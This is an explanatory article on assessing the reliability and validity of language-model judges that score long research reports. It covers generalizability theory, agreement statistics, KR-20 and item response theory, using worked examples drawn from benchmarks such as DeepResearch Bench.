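# Measuring the reliability of model judges that grade long reports on several dimensions

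## How model judges grade long reports, and what reliability means

A model judge is a large language model that scores a text or gives a verdict on it using a rubric, a written set of criteria for quality. Developers use model judges to grade the output of deep research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations, because the judges cost less than expert graders. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these agents, estimates that an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to read one report thoroughly. Its model judge cost about 13 cents per task.

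Whether a model judge's score deserves trust depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is whether the score would stay the same if someone repeated the grading under other, equally acceptable conditions. Validity is whether the score measures the quality it is named after. Specialists in educational testing developed this distinction for exams and essays long before language models existed, and most of the tools described below come from them.

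### What the judge receives and returns

DeepResearch Bench sets 100 research tasks, written by domain experts in 22 fields. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted a median of about 9,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the 200 Chinese reports for these tasks that have public expert scores. The longest report had about 158,000.

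Before grading, a separate model call removes the citation marks and the reference list, because long citation strings can interfere with the scoring. The judge then receives the research task, the cleaned report and a list of criteria. The criteria are grouped under four dimensions, which are qualities scored separately: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. Each task has its own criteria. For a question about remote work and commercial property in US cities, one comprehensiveness criterion is whether the report examines how the effects differ between cities, and it carries 15% of that dimension's weight. The prompt also sets a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 is very poor, 4 to 6 is average and 8 to 10 is excellent, with fractions allowed.

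The judge writes a short analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Weighted averages of the criterion scores give four dimension scores, and a second set of weights, which the judge model also proposes for each task, combines these into a total. In Du and colleagues' example of a feasibility study on car-charging stations, the weights are 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability. A report that scored 8, 6, 9 and 8 on these dimensions would total 7.5.

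In the benchmark's main version, the judge scores each report alongside a reference report in the same prompt. Du and colleagues added the reference because they noticed that a judge scoring reports in isolation tends to give them all high marks. The published score is the target report's total divided by the sum of the two totals, so if our example report scores 7.5 and the reference scores 8.0, the result is 0.484. A published score of 48 therefore means that the report scored slightly below the reference, not that it earned 48% of the available marks.

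### Scoring formats

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one report at a time against a scale. In pairwise comparison, it receives two reports and returns a preference. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes the protocol of DeepConsult, a pairwise benchmark. The judge compares each report with a baseline report on four dimensions and returns win, loss or tie. The order of the two reports is random because position can affect the verdict. Du and colleagues' main version combines the two methods, so the judge sees two reports but gives each its own score.

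A criterion checklist breaks quality into statements that a judge marks as met or not met. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ResearchQA, a checklist benchmark, has 21,400 questions with an average of about 7.5 rubric items each, and scores an answer by the share of items it satisfies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) places checklists at the most detailed end of a range of rubrics that educators already used. Holistic rubrics give one overall judgment, analytic rubrics give a score for each dimension, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes or no.

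Each format has a drawback. Pointwise scores are comparable across reports only if the judge uses the scale consistently. Pairwise comparisons don't need a consistent scale, but they don't show whether both reports are poor. Checklist items are easier to verify individually, but with 7 or 8 items, one changed verdict moves the score by about 13 percentage points. A report also gets no credit for a good idea that the checklist's writer didn't foresee.

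Du and colleagues score all four dimensions in one call, so the judge generates its insight scores with its comprehensiveness scores already in context. This lets one strong impression influence every score, a possible source of halo (correlation between dimension scores beyond what the reports' real qualities explain). Using a separate call for each dimension keeps earlier scores from influencing later ones, but it requires sending a 10,000-token report four times. Some halo may remain, since the same model can react to the same surface features in all four calls.

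### Observed score, true score and error

Suppose the judge gives a report 7 for insight. A rerun of the same prompt gives 6.5, and a reworded prompt gives 7.5. In classical test theory, which grew out of work by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, each of these observed scores is X = T + E, where T is the true score and E is the error.

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define a "true score" as the average of the observed scores over replications of the measurement procedure and, despite the name, not as the real amount of the quality being measured. The true score therefore depends on what counts as a replication. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, lists other occasions, other editions of the test and other raters. Lee and Harris hold that no definition is universally correct and that the choice depends on what the scores are for. If a replication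 means running one fixed prompt again on one model version, the true score is the mean over those runs. If it means using any sensible prompt on any of three judge models, the true score may be a different number, usually with more error around it.

The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores: ρ = σ²(T) / σ²(X). If observed scores across a set of reports have a variance of 2.0 and true scores account for 1.5 of it, reliability is 0.75.

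Defining replication too narrowly makes reliability look higher than it is. Lee and Harris describe an investigator who wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank order with different questions, possibly on a different day, but who computes the coefficient from a single sitting. The data don't capture day-to-day error, so the coefficient will probably be too high. A developer makes the same mistake by setting the judge's temperature (the randomness of its sampling) to zero, rerunning one prompt and reporting near-perfect consistency, when readers would have accepted a dozen other prompts in its place.

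### Why a reliable judge can measure the wrong thing

A judge that adds a bonus for length can become more reliable but less valid. If real insight varies across the reports with a variance of 1.0 and random error adds 0.5, reliability without the bonus is 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. Suppose the bonus also varies across reports with a variance of 1.0, independently of insight. Because each report gets the same bonus on every replication, the bonus belongs to T, not E, and reliability rises to 2.0/2.5, or 0.80. But the correlation between the scores and real insight falls from 0.82 to 0.63. Lee and Harris show this more generally for biased estimates of ability. They note that bias can damage validity without affecting reliability, and that if its variance enters the coefficient at all, it counts as true-score variance and raises reliability.

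Chen, Dong and colleagues describe a report written for a user who asked how to simulate an external electric field in the chemistry program Gaussian when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on program syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. The model Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26; the human score was 5.87. One case isn't enough to show that the judge consistently rewards coverage. If it does, rerunning it will only produce more scores near 9.

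Scores must be reliable to be valid, because a judge whose scores scatter at random cannot measure insight or anything else. A reliability study is therefore worth doing first, even though it does not show whether the scores are valid.

### Facets, and the origin of generalizability theory

Classical test theory combines every departure from the true score into a single error term, E. But rerunning the judge, rewording its prompt and changing the judge model are separate causes of error that need different remedies. A facet is a condition of scoring that could have been different, such as the prompt wording or the judge model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, traces most of the variability in AI evaluation to prompt format, random sampling, disagreement between raters and the choice of test items.

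A facet can shift all scores by the same amount. For example, one judge model may score every report a point lower than another does. This difference in severity does not change the ranking, so it matters only when someone compares the scores with a fixed standard. A facet can also interact with the reports, as when one judge model gives higher scores to reports with many tables and another gives them lower scores. This changes the ranking, and subtracting a constant does not correct it. Interactions can involve more than one facet, as when rewording the prompt leads only one judge model to score reports with many tables higher.

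Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser published the theory that separates these effects in 1963, as generalizability theory. Most researchers date it from the monograph the three wrote with Nanda in 1972, but Brennan and Liao (2020) point out in *Generalizability Theory References* that the research for that book was done mainly in the 1960s. Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain in *Generalizability Theory* that the theory was developed because a single, undifferentiated error term was too crude for measurements with several sources of error. The theory kept the idea of an average over replications and used analysis of variance to divide up the error. It also replaced the true score with the universe score, the average a report would get over all the scoring conditions that the user is willing to accept. The name changed because different users accept different conditions, so one report can have several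 universe scores.

Shavelson and Webb's worked example shows why it helps to separate the sources of error. Two interviewers each questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for psychiatric impairment. On the anxiety scale, a single interviewer and a single rater gave a coefficient of only 0.33 for telling survivors apart. Classical theory would have provided only that low number. Separating the sources showed that the interaction between survivor and interviewer had a variance of 1.82, nearly as much as the real differences between survivors (1.84), while the interaction between survivor and rater had a variance of only 0.27. On those figures, a second rater alone would raise the coefficient to about 0.40 and a second interviewer alone to about 0.48; with two of each it was 0.56. Estimates from 20 people are rough, as Shavelson and Webb warn of such samples.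 Similarly, a team whose scores vary mainly with the prompt would gain more from using several prompts than from paying for a second judge model.

### Graded essays as the closest precedent

Essay raters work without an answer key. They read an open-ended text and apply a rubric, often on several dimensions, and they differ from one another both in severity and in what they give credit for. A model judge has the same task, and Chen, Han and colleagues note that the rubric itself came to language models from educational measurement. *Generalizability theory and example* applies generalizability theory to performance assessments, the wider family of tests in which people judge a piece of work. A century of experience with essay raters is therefore the best available guide to which errors to look for in model judges, but it is a weaker guide to how large those errors will be, for three reasons.

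Long reports differ most obviously in length from the texts in earlier benchmarks for model judges. Those texts averaged between 94 and 446 tokens by Chen, Dong and colleagues' count, compared with about 9,250 in their own collection. Long texts also raise problems that short ones hardly have, such as consistency between distant sections and the balance of depth across subtopics.

The quality of a research report also depends on documents outside it, whereas a rater can usually grade a school essay from the text alone. Du and colleagues check sources in a separate procedure that pairs each cited statement with its web page and asks a model whether the page supports it. The results can differ from the quality scores. Google's agent scored higher than Perplexity's on overall quality (48.9 against 42.3), but a smaller share of its citations were supported (81% against 90%). A judge that receives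 the report without its citations cannot detect this difference.

The third difference is expertise. In another of Chen, Dong and colleagues' cases, a user asked about Streamable HTTP, an Anthropic technology, and the report mostly described an older streaming method. Qwen3-Max did not distinguish the two and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. Human raters with the right knowledge are scarce and slow, and their scores are not a definitive standard, since Du and colleagues' experts agreed with one another on 68% of comparisons between reports. Those experts spent about an hour and a half on each set of four reports, or about 22 minutes per report, which is less than the paper's figure for a thorough review.

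### Agreement statistics

Studies of model judges often summarize all of this with a single statistic for agreement, either between judges or between a judge and experts. Three such statistics appear repeatedly in these studies.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation does the same with their ranks. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters on an ordered scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between their scores to the average expected if each rater's scores were randomly shuffled among the reports. Because the differences are squared, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 − D(observed)/D(expected), where D is disagreement, but its expected disagreement is calculated from all raters' scores pooled. It can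 be used with any number of raters and with missing scores, and the user can choose how to measure the distance between two scores.

Five invented reports show how the three differ. An expert scores them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Judge A scores every report one point higher than the expert does. Judge B's average matches the expert's, but it swaps the scores of two pairs of reports that are next to each other in the expert's ranking.

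| | Scores | Correlation with expert | Quadratic weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judge B | 5, 4, 7, 6, 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Correlation does not detect Judge A's generosity, and would stay at 1.00 if A added three points to every score or used only half the scale. Both judges' faults lower kappa, but kappa does not distinguish between them, even though subtracting one point would correct A's scores completely and would not improve B's. Alpha has the same weakness. In a pool of five judges, one erratic judge lowers alpha, but alpha does not show which judge it is.

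A judge's correlation with experts also depends on how the scores are averaged. Du and colleagues tested a plain prompt that asks only for an overall score. Its average scores for the four agents correlated with the experts' at 0.99, but the average correlation within single tasks was 0.40, even after removing tasks on which the experts disagreed badly. The 0.99 figure rests on four points and supports a ranking of the four agents, while 0.40 is the relevant figure for choosing between two reports on the same question.

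All three statistics also depend on how much the reports differ. If every report deserves a score between 7 and 8, a judge within half a point of the expert can still get a poor coefficient. High agreement on any of the three also doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, because, as Stanford AIMS Lab observes, two judges can have the same bias. For example, two models that both reward length will agree very well.

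## Matching the study design to the question

A team that scores every report with one prompt cannot later determine how much the prompt's wording affected the scores. Before scoring begins, the team has to decide what it wants to distinguish with the scores, how people will use them, and which other scoring conditions it would accept.

### Reports or systems

The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish, usually individual reports or the systems that wrote them. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for deep research agents, three experts rated the breadth, depth and overall quality of 72 reports, which six agents had written on 12 cases. The same data provide 72 objects for a study of reports but only six for a study of agents. In a study of agents, the case becomes a facet, because an agent may do well on one case and badly on another. This variation makes an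 agent's average uncertain even if the judge's scores contain no error. With only one report per agent and case, the data cannot show whether a poor report reflects a weakness on that case or an unlucky run.

The choice also determines which differences count as signal. Someone choosing between two reports on the same question gains nothing from a judge that can tell easy cases from hard ones. But a coefficient computed over all 72 reports is higher because differences between cases are included in the true-score variance. A judge's performance can vary greatly with the comparison being made, as with Du and colleagues' plain prompt, which ranked agents well but did poorly within tasks.

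A study that compares system rankings has few data points, however many verdicts the judge returns. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges each compare answers from nine systems in about 4,000 pairings, then compared each judge's ranking with the ranking from human votes. It used Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Two judges scored 0.889 (2 of the 36 system pairs reversed), two scored 0.667 (6 reversed) and one scored 0.167 (15 reversed). All five results fell within the range that randomly placed errors would produce, so with nine systems, the ranking alone could not show whether a judge was biased or merely noisy.

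### Ranking or face value

Generalizability theory has one coefficient for scores used to rank reports and another for scores read at face value. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is the universe-score variance divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of errors that change the ranking. The dependability coefficient, Φ, also counts any shift that affects all reports equally as error, so it is never higher than Eρ².

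*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the gap with simulated scores for 120 short requests by learners of English. Three models each score every request five times under each of four prompts. For a single score from one model and one prompt, Eρ² is 0.74 and Φ is 0.67. Φ is lower because the models differ in severity, with average scores from 2.41 to 2.97 on a scale from 0 to 5.

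A rule such as "release any report that scores 7 or more" depends on the absolute scores, and so does comparing this month's scores with last month's if the prompt has changed. Picking the best of four drafts with one judge configuration requires only a ranking. DeepResearch Bench's published score falls between these cases because it is relative to a reference report. In the earlier example, a judge one point harsher on both reports would give 0.481 instead of 0.484. The ratio therefore removes most of a uniform shift, but not a shift that affects only one of the two reports.

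### Which prompts, models, repeats and orders count

The universe of admissible observations is the set of conditions that a user would accept in place of one another. To list these conditions, the team needs to know what makes up a single one. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge configuration by its model checkpoint, chat template, rubric, decoder (the sampling settings), parser (the code that extracts the verdict) and serving backend. Changing any of these components creates a new configuration. The team has to decide whether to vary each component or hold it constant.

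Prompts are the hardest to decide on. Kishore argues that a paraphrase that changes the rubric is a different instrument. If one prompt tells the judge to reward originality under "insight" and another does not, the two sets of scores will differ because they measure different qualities, and a study that treats the prompts as interchangeable will count that difference as error. If the paraphrases are nearly identical, the study will hide how much wording matters. Kishore recommends fixing the rubric first, then varying the order of the descriptors, the role given to the judge and the output format. Two experts should then confirm, before scoring, that the versions are equivalent.

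Other researchers differ on which prompt changes to test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, holds both the rubric and the answer format constant, because a new format can change how software reads the answer or even what the judge assesses. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, allow only typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They treat a reordered rubric as a new instrument because such changes substantially alter a model's output. That is a weak reason to exclude them from a study of prompt error, since a change in scores when the rubric's meaning stays the same is the error the study should measure. The narrow set does suit the question Choi and colleagues ask, which is whether one chosen prompt keeps giving stable scores after trivial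 edits.

Repeated runs of the same configuration measure only the randomness of sampling. In Kishore's simulation, five such runs agree closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, but a single score has a generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) of only 0.74 when it is meant to generalize across prompts and models. When the prompt contains two reports, as in DeepResearch Bench's main version, their order is also a facet. Rerunning the judge with the reports in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because the rerun reproduces it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) documents judges whose scores agree with their own reruns at above 0.95 despite a severe position bias.

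Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes expensive. Messing advises running a small pilot over the factors that vary in deployment, then spending the rest of the budget on the factors where the pilot finds the most variance.

### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if the conditions in the study represent a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. Researchers normally treat dimensions as fixed, because anyone who repeated the grading would use the same ones, and a reader who wants an insight score would not accept a readability score instead.

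Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, show how a coefficient changes when scales are treated as fixed rather than random. Two trained raters scored 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren on eight scales, from audience awareness to punctuation. Φ for the average score was 0.89 with the scales random and 0.95 with them fixed. Some children did better on some scales than on others, and fixing the scales counted that variation as part of the universe score instead of as error. Huebner and colleagues warn against fixing a facet merely to get a higher number. They also give a reason for treating the scales as random, which is that specialists in second-language learning might have written quite different ones, and a claim about writing in general has to allow for those differences.

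For research reports, it makes sense to fix the dimensions but not always the criteria under them. DeepResearch Bench uses one set of comprehensiveness criteria for each task, but a model could have written many others. If the score is meant to describe comprehensiveness and not success on that particular set, the criteria are a random facet. Fixing the dimensions also makes it possible to analyze each one separately. This matters because the children in the Norwegian study differed more in sentence construction (a variance of 0.96) than in legibility (0.42).

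Judge models can be treated as fixed or random. Messing treats them as fixed because developers choose a judge deliberately rather than sampling one from a population of models. Kishore treats them as random if the claim is about how any capable model would grade. In the simulation, with four prompts, three models and one run, the interaction between responses and models contributes 0.051 to an error variance of 0.079. Treating the models as fixed moves that 0.051 into the universe-score variance and leaves an error variance of 0.028, so Eρ² rises from 0.93 to 0.98 even though the judges are no better. The higher figure is correct only for the narrower claim about the verdict of these three models.

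### Crossed and nested designs

Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. Kishore's design crosses responses, prompts and models, since each response gets a score from every model under every prompt. A facet is nested if each of its conditions occurs within only one condition of another. Runs are nested within prompts, because the third run of one prompt doesn't correspond to the third run of another. Criteria are nested within tasks in DeepResearch Bench, because each task has its own list.

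Some kinds of nesting invalidate a comparison. If one judge model scores all of agent A's reports and another scores all of agent B's, nobody can tell whether the higher-scoring agent is better or had a more lenient judge. The same problem arises when a provider updates a judge model halfway through a study and the remaining reports all come from one agent.

Human raters often have to work in nested designs because no one can read every report. With model judges, a fully crossed design is affordable. Scoring 72 reports with every combination of four prompts and three models takes 864 gradings, which costs about $112 at the 13 cents per task that Du and colleagues reported. Expert scores for the same reports will usually still be nested or incomplete.

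### Choosing reports that match the intended use

Reliability falls when the reports differ little from one another, which psychometricians call range restriction. If the error variance stays at 0.5, a drop in true-score variance from 2.0 to 0.5 lowers reliability from 0.80 to 0.50.

The reports in the study should cover the range of quality that the judge will grade in use, and no more. Adding a few deliberately terrible reports would raise the reliability coefficient but wouldn't help a team choose between strong agents. Reliability can also depend on the kind of task. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, reports agreement between three judge models on factual correctness separately for question answering and summarization because it differed so much between the two.

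Unusual inputs can distort a pooled figure in the same way. Usami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of identical texts, for which the right verdict is always a tie. The model declared a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary texts but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or blank ones, so the pooled error rate was 67% even though it made no errors on ordinary text.

### KR-20 and the missing judge

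Range restriction is especially misleading when the judge never varies. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested three statistics that a team can compute from one round of verdicts without expert labels.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random subset of them, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Zhu often replaced a missing statement with a distractor, a sentence on the same subtopic with different content. For example, one answer about refrigerators said that evaporation releases heat into the interior. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly did not count this as the checklist's statement about evaporation, but it credited the answer with mentioning an expansion valve, which the answer never did.

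The judge's output could be parsed into ten verdicts for 180 of the answers. Of those verdicts, 4.72% were wrong, almost always because the judge accepted a statement that was absent. It accepted 10.4% of absent statements and rejected 0.1% of present ones.

The first statistic was the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures whether the items on a yes-or-no checklist tend to go together:

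KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

Here K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers that meet item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the scorer. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum in the numerator and the coefficient is zero. If answers that meet one item tend to meet others, the totals vary more and the coefficient rises.

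KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free ones, so treating 0.52 as the judge's reliability would make even a perfect scorer look mediocre. The match is partly a coincidence. Random errors at the judge's rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again. With only 13 questions left after the parsing failures, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.073 to 0.074, so the result doesn't prove that judge errors leave KR-20 unchanged.

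Zhu's simulations provide stronger evidence. With the error rate held at 4.72%, making the answers more varied in quality raised the average KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge that erred on 10% of verdicts and one that erred on 20% got almost the same KR-20 (0.451 and 0.457) when the second graded a more varied set of answers. Errors lower KR-20, by 0.46 at an error rate of 30% on the most varied set, but nobody can infer the error rate from KR-20 without knowing how varied the answers are.

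### Two statistics for pass marks

A team that uses a judge to pass or fail reports wants to know how often the decisions are right. Φ(λ), the dependability index for a pass mark λ, is the average squared distance of the universe scores from the pass mark, divided by the average squared distance of the observed scores from it. A value of 0.60 means that 60% of the observed squared distance comes from universe scores, so it can't be read as the share of correct decisions, even though both run from 0 to 1.

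Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates the probability that an answer's pass or fail result on the ten checklist items matches the result it would get on the whole domain of possible items. The method treats the ten items as a sample from that domain. An answer that would meet 55% of the items in the domain might meet only four of the ten by chance, and this counts as an error even if the scorer marked every item correctly.

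Zhu computed both statistics on the judge's verdicts and on the error-free ones, for which the true accuracy is 1 by construction.

| Items needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), error-free | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
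| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

At a pass mark of four or five, the judge scores better on both statistics than a scorer that makes no mistakes. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is still useful for its original purpose, such as when a model has written the criteria for a report and we want to know whether the report would have passed on another list of criteria.

The arguments about what each statistic measures apply equally to long reports, because they depend on the study design, not the texts. The error rates do not apply, because Zhu tested one judge on short answers that repeated the checklist's sentences word for word. Grading those answers is closer to spotting sentences than to assessing an argument.

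### Questions and the quantities that answer them

Zhu pairs the questions that teams ask with the quantities that answer them, and with the substitutes that they might wrongly use.

| Question | Quantity that answers it | What it requires | Tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge's pass or fail correct? | Accuracy against correct verdicts | Correct verdicts | Φ(λ) or Livingston–Lewis accuracy |
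| Where does the judge err, and in which direction? | Rates of false acceptance and false rejection for each checklist item | Correct verdicts | One reliability coefficient for the whole rubric |
| Do decisions depend on the prompt's wording? | Variance due to wording | Several wordings | Agreement between reruns of one prompt |
| Do the checklist items rank responses consistently? | KR-20 | Neither | KR-20 read as a property of the judge |
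| Would the result survive another sample of items? | Livingston–Lewis consistency and accuracy | Neither | Accuracy against correct verdicts on the same items |

The first three questions are about the judge, and answering each requires either correct verdicts or a varied prompt. For long reports, correct verdicts usually mean expert ones, which contain errors of their own. Varying the prompt is cheaper. Zhu proposes giving the judge the same responses and checklist under several wordings of the instruction, but tested this design only in simulation, not on a real model. For a simulated judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, rerunning would give a perfect 1.00, while varying the wording gave an average Φ of 0.865. Three wordings are too few for a precise result, though. In 200 simulated studies of the same judge, the middle 90% of Φ values ran from 0.67 to 0.99. Varying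 the wording also cannot detect a bias that the judge shows under every wording.

### Does low marginal reliability show an incapable judge?

Choi and colleagues vary the prompt and then go further, using item response theory, a framework that exam designers use to estimate a candidate's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. They treat each text as a candidate and each version of the prompt as a question. The probability that a text gets a score of at least k is

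P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where θ is the text's underlying quality, βₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes as likely as not, and α is how sharply the prompt separates good texts from bad. Each prompt version has its own α and β, but all versions share the same θ for a given text.

They argue that ordinary agreement statistics mix the judge's behavior with differences between the texts. Raw scores are also hard to compare when one judge uses all five points of a scale and another uses only the top three, whereas estimates of θ put both judges on a common scale. The method also helps tell different problems apart. In their experiments, more detailed instructions mostly made a judge less sensitive to prompt edits, while a change of rating scale mostly affected its marginal reliability. McDonald's ω, an older measure of internal consistency, stayed high almost everywhere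 and so did little to reveal either problem.

Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. A low value may reflect the task rather than the judge. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 when it rated the relevance of news summaries but 0.39 when it rated whether chat replies were understandable. All seven models tested scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on understandability, so the task is a more likely cause than a separate shortcoming in each model. Understandability was rated yes or no, and if nearly every reply is understandable, the scores contain little information for telling replies apart. These results cast doubt on the interpretation by Choi and colleagues, who use a threshold of 0.7 and write that a model with a low value "lacks fundamental capability to serve as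 a judge".

Changing the scale can also raise a model above the threshold. When rating the naturalness of chat replies, one of the two GPT-4o models rose from 0.57 to above 0.9 when the scale went from three points to five. High reliability doesn't prove that a model is capable. On images, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but correlations with human ratings were close to zero. Choi and colleagues test agreement with humans separately, in a second stage.

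Zhu objects that marginal reliability, like any other reliability ratio, is subject to range restriction. The model sets the spread of quality to 1 for any set of texts, so when the texts are close in quality, the same judge error looks larger relative to the differences between them. Varying the prompt does not remove this problem.

Comparisons between judges are easier to defend when the judges grade the same texts on the same scale. In one such comparison, on the helpfulness of chatbot answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a reliability of 0.86, while both Llama 4 models were below 0.7. The gap can therefore be attributed to how consistently the judges separate the answers, but it doesn't show how accurately they do so. When reliability is below 0.7, it is best to check the spread of the reports and the rating scale before replacing the model.

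### What to report

Zhu recommends four lines for any published account of a judge's reliability:

- The set of responses: the number of checklist items, responses and questions, the standard deviation of the correct totals, and the average correlation between items.
- Each coefficient next to its value on the correct verdicts, as with KR-20 above.
- Φ(λ), if used, under the name "dependability coefficient" and never compared with an accuracy.
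- The judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, overall and for each checklist item, with confidence intervals that allow for responses to the same question resembling one another.

Only the last line describes the judge directly, and it is also the most useful for deciding what to fix. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five. Teams that have correct verdicts for only some of their responses can report the second and fourth lines for those responses.

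Kishore's checklist also covers the study design. It asks for every prompt wording and how the team established that the wordings were equivalent, the model versions and access dates, the sampling settings, and which facets the team treated as fixed and why. It also asks for the rate of unusable outputs and how the team handled them, because the handling can change the result considerably. At a pass mark of five items, Zhu's judge was right on 92.8% of the 180 answers with usable output, but on only 79.5% of all 210 if each unusable output counts as a wrong decision.

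## Estimating sources of error and planning the number of ratings

Once several judges have scored the same reports, a G-study splits the variance of the scores into components, one for each source. A D-study then uses those components to predict how reliable the scores would be with a different number of judges, prompts or repeats. For a small table, both calculations take a few lines of arithmetic.

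### Four reports and three judges

Suppose three judges score four reports for insight on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores are invented.

| Report | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The report means differ from the overall mean of 6 by 2, 0, −1 and −1, and the squares add up to 6. Each mean comes from three scores, so the sum of squares for reports is 3 × 6 = 18. Dividing by the three degrees of freedom (the number of reports minus one) gives a mean square of 6. The judge means differ from 6 by 1, −1 and 0, and the squares add up to 2. Each mean comes from four scores and there are two degrees of freedom, so the mean square for judges is 4 × 2 / 2 = 4.

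The residual is the part of a score that the report's mean and the judge's severity don't explain. Report B averages 6 and Judge 2 scores one point below average, so the expected score is 5. Judge 2 gave B a 6, so the residual is 1. Judge 3's residual on B is −1. On report C, Judge 2's residual is −1 and Judge 3's is 1. The other eight residuals are zero. The squared residuals add up to 4, and there are (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, so the residual mean square is 4/6 = 0.667.

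The mean square for reports includes residual error as well as differences in quality, because residual error would make the reports' averages differ a little even if all four were equally good. Since there are three judges, the expected mean square for reports is the residual variance plus three times the report variance. For judges, it is the residual variance plus four times the judge variance. The next step, which Stanford AIMS Lab calls the method of moments, is to set each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solve for the variance components.

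- Reports: (6 − 0.667) / 3 = 1.778
- Judges: (4 − 0.667) / 4 = 0.833
- Residual: 0.667

The residual component may arise because judges 2 and 3 consistently disagree about reports B and C, or because their scores change from run to run. A team cannot tell these causes apart with only one score per cell, so it would have to run each judge at least twice on each report to find out.

### Predicting reliability from the components

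Averaging over n judges divides both kinds of error by n:

Eρ² = 1.778 / (1.778 + 0.667/n)

Φ = 1.778 / (1.778 + 0.667/n + 0.833/n)

| Judges | Eρ² (ranking) | Φ (face value) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The two coefficients differ only because Φ also counts differences in the judges' severity as error, and these have a variance of 0.833. To reach a coefficient of 0.90, a team needs four judges if it uses the scores only for ranking and eight if it uses the scores themselves.

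Eρ² applies only if the same judges score every report. If each report had its own judge, differences in severity between judges would also affect the ranking, and its reliability with one score per report would be 0.54 instead of 0.73.

Extra judges help less when judges already agree. In the Norwegian essay study by Huebner and colleagues, the two trained raters differed so little that the projected Φ for a weighted average of the eight scales was 0.92 with one rater and would rise to 0.98 with four. Because variance components can differ between dimensions, a team that reports separate scores for insight and readability should repeat the calculation for each.

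Readers can't tell from a reliability coefficient how far apart two scores must be to be distinguished from rating error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, recommends also reporting the minimum detectable difference, 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)), where σ²(δ) is the error variance for rankings. With three judges, σ²(δ) is 0.667/3 = 0.222 and the minimum detectable difference is about 1.3 points. The two-point gap between reports A and B exceeds this threshold, but the one-point gap between B and C does not. Twelve scores are too few to estimate the threshold precisely, and allowing for the small sample would raise it to about 1.6 points.

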